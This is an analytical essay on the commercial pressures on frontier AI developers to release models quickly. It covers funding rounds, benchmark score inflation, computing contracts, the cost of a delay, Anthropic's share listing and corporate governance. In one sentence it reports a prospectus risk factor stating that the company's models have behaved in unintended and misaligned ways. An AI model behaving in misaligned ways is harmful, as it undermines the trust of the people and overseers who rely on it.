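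The evidence is better for the first step, that new models bring in revenue. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an account of the company's prospectus, reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That figure somewhat overstates how much revenue depends on new models, because many customers move to the newest version but would have kept paying for the old one. They might not have stayed long, though. The same article describes steep price cuts across the industry and freely downloadable models that trail the best paid ones by about four months.

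Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) connects the slowdown with a period when customers liked Anthropic's new models less and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. This explanation is his own judgement, and he also mentions limits on how customers' data could be handled and a possible summer lull. Even if losing ground to OpenAI did slow Anthropic's growth, its revenue still rose, and within weeks the company carried out the largest share sale on record.

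The faster a company burns cash, the more often it has to raise money. Peterson cites a September 2026 *Financial Times* report on a private presentation in which OpenAI projected a cash deficit of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. That averages about $56 billion a year, or $4.6 billion a month. The $122 billion round would cover a little over two years at that rate, if investors paid all of it and OpenAI spent evenly. When Peterson includes these losses in his calculation, the revenue OpenAI needs in year ten rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. With losses this large, OpenAI must persuade new investors well before the end of the decade, and it will want a strong model to show them.

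A company can reduce its deficit by buying less computing capacity, but how much it can cut depends on the contracts it has already signed. Anthropic shows that a frontier developer can come close to covering its costs. Its operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million on $16.3 billion of revenue, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing*. Most of the $80.7 billion loss in the headline arose because Anthropic's rising valuation increased the value of debts that lenders could convert into shares. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

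Companies can also use fundraising to weaken their competitors. Max Altman, a venture investor, told Garfinkle that fast-growing AI companies were deliberately taking up capital so that the best funds would have less reason to back their competitors. If this works, a short lead has a longer effect, because the money the leader raises is no longer available to its rivals. In Gan's terms, this would raise κ, the value of a head start. But Altman was describing AI start-ups in general, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later raised record sums within months of each other.

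### Money with conditions attached

An investor can tie money directly to progress through a *conditional tranche*, a part of the investment that it pays only if the company meets a stated condition. Press reports have linked part of SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI to the company's legal restructuring, and part of Amazon's 2026 investment to a stock-market listing or a capability milestone. Nairametrics lists the 2026 commitments without any conditions, so the Amazon terms are best treated as unconfirmed.

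Such conditions would affect releases in different ways. A company can meet a restructuring deadline through legal and regulatory work, without releasing a model any sooner. A stock market listing depends on accounts, management and market sentiment. Only a capability milestone would tie the funding to building a stronger model, and the developer might be able to meet it with a system that it never releases. The exact wording of such a clause would determine whether it speeds up releases or only research.

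Anthropic has a similar arrangement. TheWrap reports that Amazon has agreed to lend it up to $15 billion in three parts of $5 billion each, and mentions no condition for any of them. Payment in parts is common and need not involve a performance target. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June 2026. Each $5 billion part is less than 4 percent of that, so losing one would hardly be enough to make the company rush a release. A loan tied to a performance target could decide the launch date for a developer with only a few months' cash left.

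### Rankings and how to inflate them

If investors do reward the leading model, they need a way to identify it, and most rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Developers choose which benchmark scores to publish when they launch a model. PitchBook observed that OpenAI no longer reported results on SWE-bench Verified, an older programming test on which Claude Opus 4.8 led. OpenAI had good reason to stop, because its audit had found faulty tests and signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, investors comparing launch announcements have to work with different tests from different companies.

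Every benchmark result contains some luck, so repeated testing can raise a score without improving the model. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 1 point (one standard deviation). If the developer tests all ten in private and publishes only the best result, that result will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A rival that tests one version once gets no such advantage. Some leads on Epoch AI's index have been smaller than 1.5 points.

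In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) treat leaderboard manipulation as a documented problem, citing *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) by Singh and colleagues. They simulate a market with six developers, one testing body, a regulator, news media, 51 groups of customers and four kinds of funder. In each of 40 rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. Each model's published score is its best so far, so luck can raise the score but not lower it.

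In the simulation, developers learn which skills the tests reward and invest in those, even where customers need something else. They put too much into reasoning and coding, and too little into safety in the later rounds, when organisations make up more of the customers. When the testing body keeps its questions secret, scores match customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks, but less closely on a few, because secrecy also changes which skills earn credit.

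Dave and colleagues' simulation assumes that funders send money to high scorers, so it can't be evidence that real funders do. It does suggest that if they do, a flawed ranking gives companies a financial reason to improve whatever the ranking happens to measure. A company can often raise a test score faster than it can make a model safer.

### What market prices can add

Funding rounds are a poor way to tell how far a company's valuation depends on its model's rank rather than its revenue, because a successful model improves both and months pass between valuations. Economists often use an *event study* for such problems. They take a short period around an announcement, estimate how the share price would have moved with the rest of the market, and attribute the remaining change to the news. For a model launch, the period would have to be hours or days, so that it ended before any new sales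 could show up in the accounts.

Even so, the effect of a launch on a company's share price is hard to measure. Investors often expect a model before it appears, so the share price may already reflect it, and the company may change what it charges for its services on the same day. At Google and Meta, AI models are also only one part of a much larger business. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* describes Anthropic as the first major company at the forefront of generative AI to sell shares to the public, which makes its share price more sensitive to a launch than theirs.

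Much else also moves these prices, as the weeks around that sale show. In August, investors had talked of valuing Anthropic at $2 trillion. By early November, potential buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares the next day at $83 each, above its own range of $70 to $78, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The shares opened a day later at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion.

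Fable 5.2 may have had little to do with the recovery, although it was ahead of OpenAI's new model on the Artificial Analysis index and a rival's launch the day before the pricing did no visible harm. Technology shares in general had been falling and recovering over the same weeks, and a one-day jump of 34 percent has more to do with how the sellers set the price than with the quality of a model. A valuation that can move by half a trillion dollars overnight is a very noisy guide for management to the value of being first.

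OpenAI's round that month also depended on more than its models. It had set out to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, though two investors quoted in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the original valuation at $1.5 trillion. It settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The Hindustan Times article, based on Bloomberg's reporting, attributes investors' weaker enthusiasm to a fall in AI shares, worry about infrastructure spending, and possible new obstacles to data centres after the US midterm elections. GPT-6 Astra had also lost ground to newer models from Google and Anthropic by then, which may have contributed. The final valuation was still 47 percent above March's.

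Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied a fall of only about 4 percent in Anthropic's value when its slower third-quarter growth became known. He thinks traders already knew that its models had slipped. If so, they were following model quality before it affected the company's financial results, as one would expect if they care about which company leads. This is his interpretation of one episode, and it doesn't show how much a place in the rankings is worth.

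### Money without a product, and money in the bank

Some developers have attracted large sums with no model on the market. In February 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a $30 billion valuation. It was less than a year old and had no immediate plans for a commercial product. Around the same time Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in a blog post that revealed little about its approach. The Information's *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?* (2025) concluded that investors must be considering something besides revenue projections.

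These investors were mainly backing the people. Benchmark scores can't have influenced them, because there was no model to test. Tom Biegala, an investor quoted by Garfinkle, describes the valuations of new model companies as "option value", meaning a small chance of owning the next OpenAI or Anthropic. Such funding can reduce the pressure to release a model, since a start-up with enough money and no customers can work for years without shipping anything. But it depends on staff who can leave, as some at Thinking Machines later did. The scale is also much smaller. Thirty billion dollars is about 3 percent of what investors said Anthropic was worth in May 2026. Nothing suggests that a company could raise $65 billion at a time on its founders' reputations alone.

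Investors have less influence over companies that already have a great deal of money. Anthropic still held most of the $141 billion it had raised by the end of June 2026, and the share sale brought in roughly $79 billion more. Shareholders can't ask for their money back because a model is late. They can refuse to fund the next round, but that threat is weak against a company that doesn't need one for years.

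Exame (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that both companies' valuations force them to accelerate even as their leaders call for caution. Bankers were working with revenue projections of $190 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic in 2028, and Exame doubts that the company can reach them without a steady supply of more capable models. But its reporting also includes evidence against this view. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because events in AI safety made it a bad time, and that the company felt no pressure to list. OpenAI's finance chief said that it had plenty of cash after the $122 billion round. OpenAI used this freedom to postpone a listing, but it kept releasing models.

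On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said that the company would take as long as necessary to train and release its systems, and that its improved finances strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei has new shareholders and a reputation for caution to protect, so his statement shows what Anthropic wants people to expect of it, and its conduct under pressure will be better evidence of what it will do.

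However, money can only do so much to make a lab more willing to wait. In Gan's baseline, the cost of waiting makes up less than a tenth of the racing hurdle. The rest comes from the prize and the advantage of a head start, which a cash reserve doesn't reduce.

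## How do computing contracts create a need for new models?

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on data centres through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune. That is about six times the $146.6 billion it had available at the end of September in cash, short-term investments and bank credit. The company can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing for years.

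### How developers pay for chips

Under a *take-or-pay contract*, the buyer pays for reserved capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

*Vendor financing* is investment or credit from a supplier to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Broadcom, which produces Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion. The loan could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity, according to CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The standard interest rate is 9 percent, but UA.News reports that it rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The extra four points would cost Anthropic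 about $1.7 billion a year if it borrowed the full amount.

Developers also rely on debt secured on chips or data centres. In October 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to put $63 billion into a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion is outstanding and the equipment sells for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $9 billion and the financiers are still $11 billion short.

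### Which commitments are binding?

Anthropic made its contracts public in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The table summarises the main terms, which Tom's Hardware collected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
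| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft (Nvidia chips) | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | On serious breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it doesn't deliver |
| SpaceXAI (Nvidia chips) | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after first periods ending in early 2027 |
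| Nscale (Nvidia chips) | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda (Nvidia chips) | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |

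The first four rows add up to about $431 billion, more than half of the total. Anthropic gets its Nvidia chips through cloud companies, and most of that capacity is easier to give up. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, will charge Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. Over a year, that is more than a third of the $103 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for the five largest contracts. Anthropic could soon cancel the SpaceXAI contract with three months' notice.

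OpenAI's terms are harder to check because it has filed its prospectus only confidentially. In 2025, it announced a partnership with Oracle worth more than $300 billion over five years, $250 billion in additional purchases from Microsoft, and a $38 billion deal with Amazon over seven years. AMD agreed to supply chips drawing six gigawatts of power and gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as delivery and share-price targets are met. The companies presented these as signed agreements but didn't publish full cancellation terms.

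OpenAI and Nvidia at first signed only a letter of intent, which states what companies hope to agree and usually isn't binding. The September 2025 letter covered at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems and up to $100 billion of investment by Nvidia. Five months later, Nvidia committed only $30 billion.

Some plans become firm obligations. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, while Microsoft and Nvidia would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. A year later, the minimum Anthropic was contractually obliged to spend with Microsoft was 50% higher than that $30 billion.

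### From a chip order to a new model

Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to guess how much customers will want. Seoyoung Kim, a finance professor quoted in finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026), said many buyers don't know how much computing they will need next year.

Ordering too little is expensive too. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reported that OpenAI had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice in 2025, when demand exceeded its expectations. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service, fell from 40 to 33 percent. A developer that fears a shortage will order extra capacity and then have to find customers for it.

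Anthropic's customers have not made spending commitments that match its computing contracts. Five of them supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Peterson points out that fixed payments leave Anthropic exposed if customers spend less than it expects.

Developers plan to close this gap with stronger models. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) says OpenAI expects its revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve its successors and a warning that the company will lose to rivals if this fails.

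However, the contracts are partly a result of the race to build new models. In early 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would spend $665 billion on training and running models, with nearly $440 billion of that going to training. A company that planned fewer new models would have ordered much less capacity. Once it has signed the contracts, though, it saves little money by cutting back its plans.

There is less evidence that contracts determine particular release dates. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) says that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September to counter OpenAI's momentum, which suggests that competition rather than computing bills prompted the release. Mint reports that the conditions on Amazon's $15 billion of financing concern computing capacity, not model quality. Broadcom's revenue conditions come closest to rewarding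 a launch, although Anthropic could also meet them through better sales work or with revenue from an older model.

Nor are the bills urgent enough to dictate a launch date. Suppose Anthropic's revenue had stopped growing at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, with the five largest contracts running in full. Its other costs came to about $16 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so the yearly shortfall would have been

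$103 billion + $16 billion − $68 billion = $51 billion.

The $146.6 billion it had available would have lasted almost three years, even before the share sale. The contracts therefore create a need for growth over several years, and delaying a launch by a few weeks hardly affects that need.

### What would a three-month delay cost?

In February 2026, OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030. By July its plan was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Spread evenly over five years, that is $171 billion a year, or about $43 billion a quarter.

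The $43 billion figure overstates the cost of a three-month delay now, because most of the spending comes later. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) allows a rough estimate of current spending. If OpenAI takes in $36 billion in revenue as planned and spends $45 billion more than that, it will spend about $81 billion in 2026.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* puts staff and other non-computing costs at $262 billion over the whole plan, so computing makes up 77 percent of planned spending. If the share is the same in 2026, computing will cost about $62 billion that year, or $15.5 billion a quarter. That leaves an average of almost $200 billion a year for computing from 2027 to 2030. The 2026 estimate would rise if revenue beat the forecast.

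A delay costs OpenAI the revenue that the new model would have brought in, not the $15.5 billion, most of which it would owe anyway. If growth is steady, OpenAI's forecast implies that revenue rises by about 15 percent a quarter, from roughly $11 billion in the last quarter of 2026 to $12.7 billion in the first quarter of 2027.

Suppose that a three-month delay stops all growth for one quarter. If OpenAI then catches up with its plan, it loses

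$12.7 billion − $11 billion = $1.7 billion.

If it never catches up, every later quarter brings in only what OpenAI had planned for the quarter before. The losses through 2030 then add up to the difference between the last planned quarter and the starting one:

$107 billion − $11 billion = $96 billion.

That would increase the planned $278 billion deficit by about a third. Because the computing bills are largely fixed, most of the lost revenue would add to the deficit. The rest would be offset by savings on costs that rise with sales, such as the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft.

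Both cases probably overstate the initial loss, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing even in its weak third quarter. But neither counts existing customers who leave for a rival. A manager will see the delay as easily affordable if they expect customers to wait, but very expensive if they expect to lose them for good.

### Selling the spare capacity

A developer that pauses training can use its chips to serve customers instead of leaving them idle. Anthropic is well placed to do this because it runs its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply.

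In the first half of 2026, the company spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Its revenue was $16.29 billion, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent on serving. If it had shifted a tenth of its spending on training, research and internal use to serving customers and earned the same return, its revenue would have been roughly $4 billion higher. The real gain would be smaller, since the customers still waiting may not pay as much. Even so, pausing training when capacity is scarce can raise revenue for a while.

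The advantage fades as the existing model ages. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that prices for tokens, the small units of text developers charge for, had fallen nearly 60 percent since May. After such a drop, a developer must sell about two and a half times as many tokens to earn the same amount. Most of Anthropic's recent revenue came from models less than six months old, so the company could probably get through a three-month pause more easily than a year-long one.

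Hardware is only a limited obstacle to using the same capacity for training and serving models. Anthropic uses Amazon's Rainier data centres for both, although Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that the two tasks need different hardware, pointing to Amazon's separate Trainium and Inferentia chips. Specialised chips are a bigger problem for a developer that wants to rent its capacity to outsiders. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are riskier to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them.

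Renting to outsiders also depends on the market, which turned quickly in 2026. In October, data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showed that rents for Nvidia's B200 chip had risen 120 percent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. By late November, an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers said long-term rents for some advanced Nvidia chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent within weeks. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* adds that 59 percent of participants at one event for trading computing contracts wanted to sell, while 23 percent wanted to buy.

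Public prices cover only a small part of this market. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thinks the world is seriously short of computing capacity. But if several developers paused training together, they might all offer spare capacity at once, and each would get less for it.

### When the chips grow old

Chips lose value as faster ones arrive. Accountants commonly spread a chip's cost evenly over a useful life of about six years, so a $30,000 chip loses $5,000 in book value a year. If it becomes outdated after three years, its owner still has $15,000 to write off.

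In 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of overstating how long their chips would last to make their profits look better. Rents then rose, which counts against his argument. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reported in August that the rent for the older H100 chip had risen from just under $2 an hour to nearly $3 since January. Andreessen Horowitz found that every chip it tracked rented for at least 9 percent more than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. However, the firm invests in AI companies, and its data predate the fall in November.

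A developer with fixed payments pays less than the market rate if rents rise after it signs, and more if they fall. Three months is a twentieth of a five-year lease, or about $8 billion of rent on Anthropic's Broadcom leases if the payments are even. A three-month delay wastes that money only if Anthropic finds no other good use for the chips.

### Do suppliers create their own demand?

Grogan argues that supplier investments inflate both valuations and demand. A cloud company that invests in a developer gets some of the money back as sales, and the next investors use the price it paid for the shares as a reference point. Amazon, for example, had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and reported its stake as worth $60.6 billion by February 2026, using its own estimates because the shares had no market price.

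Later events weaken the argument about valuations. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly at a far higher price than investors paid in February. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier, while its computing costs rose less than fourfold. Supplier money can't explain most of that revenue growth. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with the company.

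The argument about demand for chips is stronger. Broadcom may finance a third of a very large lease of its own products. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space for Nvidia hardware. Nvidia also has $32 billion of agreements with specialist cloud companies that depend on those companies raising money and getting the equipment running. Libnanews' *Nvidia* notes that some of these commitments can shrink or lapse if they fail.

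Suppliers reply that customers want the chips anyway. Kress said customers renewing contracts for Nvidia's older Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original rate. She also said Nvidia was examining further guarantees rigorously as other sources of capital became available. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia.

Suppliers have little reason to insist on a particular launch date, because they earn money whenever developers rent chips, whether for training, serving customers or safety research. Amazon's shares in Anthropic also carry no votes. Financing from suppliers mainly affects the pace of releases by letting developers commit to more computing capacity than they could otherwise afford. Developers then need revenue to pay for that capacity.

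### The risk to lenders

In 2026, analysts warned that much of this debt depends on a few companies. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co saw "quite a concentrated bet" that two companies would earn enough to support all the financing. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, said that supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If Anthropic defaulted, for instance, Broadcom could owe up to $43 billion while losing one of its largest customers.

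Lenders can also put direct pressure on a developer in financial difficulty. According to Anthropic's prospectus, certain defaults could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once and limit its use of Broadcom's loan to pay them. Anthropic has enough cash that this is unlikely to happen soon, but a developer close to missing a payment would have a strong reason to release whatever model it could sell.

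## Does answering to public shareholders add pressure?

A company goes public when it first sells shares to anyone who wants them, in an *initial public offering* (IPO). Before then it answers to a limited group of investors. Afterwards it publishes results every quarter, analysts forecast those results, and its share price reflects investors' daily view of its prospects. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite decisions about whether to accept this scrutiny.

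OpenAI and Anthropic both filed draft prospectuses confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 12 September, Sam Altman called a listing "ill-advised", which delayed OpenAI's until at least 2027, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. Altman argued that a company that lists during a safety transition could end up putting investors' expectations first. Dario Amodei published his call for slower development the same day, but Anthropic went ahead with its listing.

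Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. They closed that day at $97.17, above the offer price of $83 but well below the opening price, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. The offering and a private sale of $26 billion in shares to six chip and technology companies together raised $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI was still raising money privately that month.

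Altman's decision to delay listing is only weak evidence that being listed speeds a company up, because OpenAI had plenty of cash and waiting also let it avoid publishing its accounts during a difficult few months.

### What Anthropic told investors

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. The first is that the company's models have behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and may do so again. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic also warns that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a near-term cost to shareholders.

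Anthropic gives up little by including these warnings, because none of them commits it to delaying anything. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk from them, so lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus. The warnings are still useful to a cautious management, because an investor who bought shares after reading that the company might hold back a product will find it hard to claim later that it hid that risk.

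Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Investors who read it the same way had little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). In the same amendment, it reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The main causes were $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching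 donations.

Sixteen days later, Anthropic sold its shares for more than it had planned to ask. Investors in a fast-growing company evidently don't insist on a profit every quarter. But much of this loss came from buying extra capacity, and investors may be less patient with a loss caused by holding back a model.

### Would investors punish a delay?

The venture investor Chamath Palihapitiya argues that safety warnings should lower the share prices of AI companies, because a company that may hold back its best product offers slower and less certain profits. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, says investor demand remains large.

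The sale supports Gerstner's view. Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million, and investors bought them all. In June, Axios had suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit duties could lead some investors to discount the stock. Some may have done so, but there were enough other buyers. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without those duties.

The buyers may also not have believed that Anthropic would slow down. The analyst Gil Luria told CNBC that investors wouldn't necessarily mind the calls for a slowdown, because the companies weren't promising to stop training models or buying computing capacity. If most investors think this way, they have already priced the shares expecting full-speed development, and would penalize a company only when it actually delayed something. But some investors took the calls seriously. AI-related shares around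 the world fell on the first trading day after Amodei's essay.

A rough calculation shows how large the penalty might be. Suppose a delay pushes all of Anthropic's future profits back by three months and changes nothing else. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, as in Peterson's reference case, the company loses

1 − 1/1.15^0.25 ≈ 3.4 percent

of its value. At the first day's closing valuation of about $1.8 trillion, that is roughly $61 billion. It is a great deal of money, but the shares fell by almost four times that percentage between the opening and the close of their first day.

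A much larger drop would mean that investors expected Anthropic to lose customers permanently because of the delay. The same fear of losing ground makes up most of the racing hurdle in Gan's model.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has said that slower releases wouldn't harm the company's growth. If she is right, shareholders have no reason to object. But Friar has a strong incentive to reassure investors, and OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will grow almost tenfold by 2030. Her claim is most plausible for short delays, or when rivals are slowing down too.

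The pressure also depends on what else the shareholders own. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, after 15 trading days. If it joined, funds that copy the index would have to buy its shares. These funds also own Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, so they gain little when Anthropic takes a customer from Google, but they would lose a lot in an AI disaster that hit the whole stock market. In principle, they should prefer a common limit on speed to a race. Nobody has tested whether they do, and they don't have enough votes at Anthropic to act on that preference.

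### Who can overrule whom?

In ordinary listed companies, unhappy shareholders can replace the directors, who can then replace the chief executive. Frontier developers have several protections against this. The entries for OpenAI reflect the restructuring it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025.

| Protection | What it does | Who could remove or weaken it |
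|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation | Directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and responsible AI development | The board and a majority of shareholder votes, under Delaware's default rule |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Founders and employees together, in Mowshowitz's reading |
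| Anthropic's founder share | Gives seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, including the other three directors | No expiry date; a founder loses their say after disposing of more than 98 percent of their shares |
| OpenAI's foundation | Appoints and removes the directors of the business; its safety committee can halt a release | The foundation's own board, subject to the attorneys general |
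| Shares with extra votes at Alphabet and Meta | Let the founders outvote everyone else | The founders, by selling or converting their shares |

Public shareholders can't choose any of Anthropic's directors against the founders' wishes. A fund that wants faster releases can complain or sell its shares, but it can't replace management. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, objects that the company wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say, but investors' limited say is the main attraction of the arrangement for anyone worried about pressure to hurry.

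Public benefit status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but seldom requires them to, because they decide how to balance the interests involved and courts usually defer to them. Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, so members of the public who think a release is reckless cannot. Listing has made such a lawsuit easier, because plaintiffs in a listed company need only $2 million worth of shares, while those in a private company need 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth about $22 billion at Anthropic's offer price.

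Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive, but the directors it elects could if they voted together. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post that describes the company before its listing, reports that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie. At that time the charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so any such mechanism would have to be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

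The founders' special share was added after the first confidential draft of the prospectus, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Four of the seven founders can decide how to use its votes, and if the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's. The trust and the founders can therefore check each other to some extent. But if both want to go faster, public benefit status is about the only protection left.

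Anthropic's founders also have a large personal stake in the share price. According to the company's amended prospectus, each holds 241 million to 245 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but the pledges aren't binding.

Other insiders have reason to watch the share price on particular dates. Most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, or until about mid-May 2027. Anthropic lets them sell some earlier, in stages partly tied to its earnings announcements, and the founders can sell a portion after the first-quarter results. A successful launch just before one of these dates would make many employees richer. There is no sign that anyone has planned a launch this way, but the dates make such a pattern easy to check for.

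OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and on paper it has a stronger safeguard than Anthropic's. Under the agreement with Delaware, its directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

However, pressure can force a board to reverse a decision it has the formal power to make. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. OpenAI had no public shareholders at the time, so private investors and employees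 can apply this much pressure without a stock market.

According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of Anthropic's founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. That would slow down a hostile investor, but also shareholders who wanted to replace reckless directors.

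### Developers that were already listed

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have had public shareholders for years, but their founders control most of the votes. In October 2026, Meta announced a plan to distribute new nonvoting shares, which helps Mark Zuckerberg keep control. A shareholder challenged the plan in court within days.

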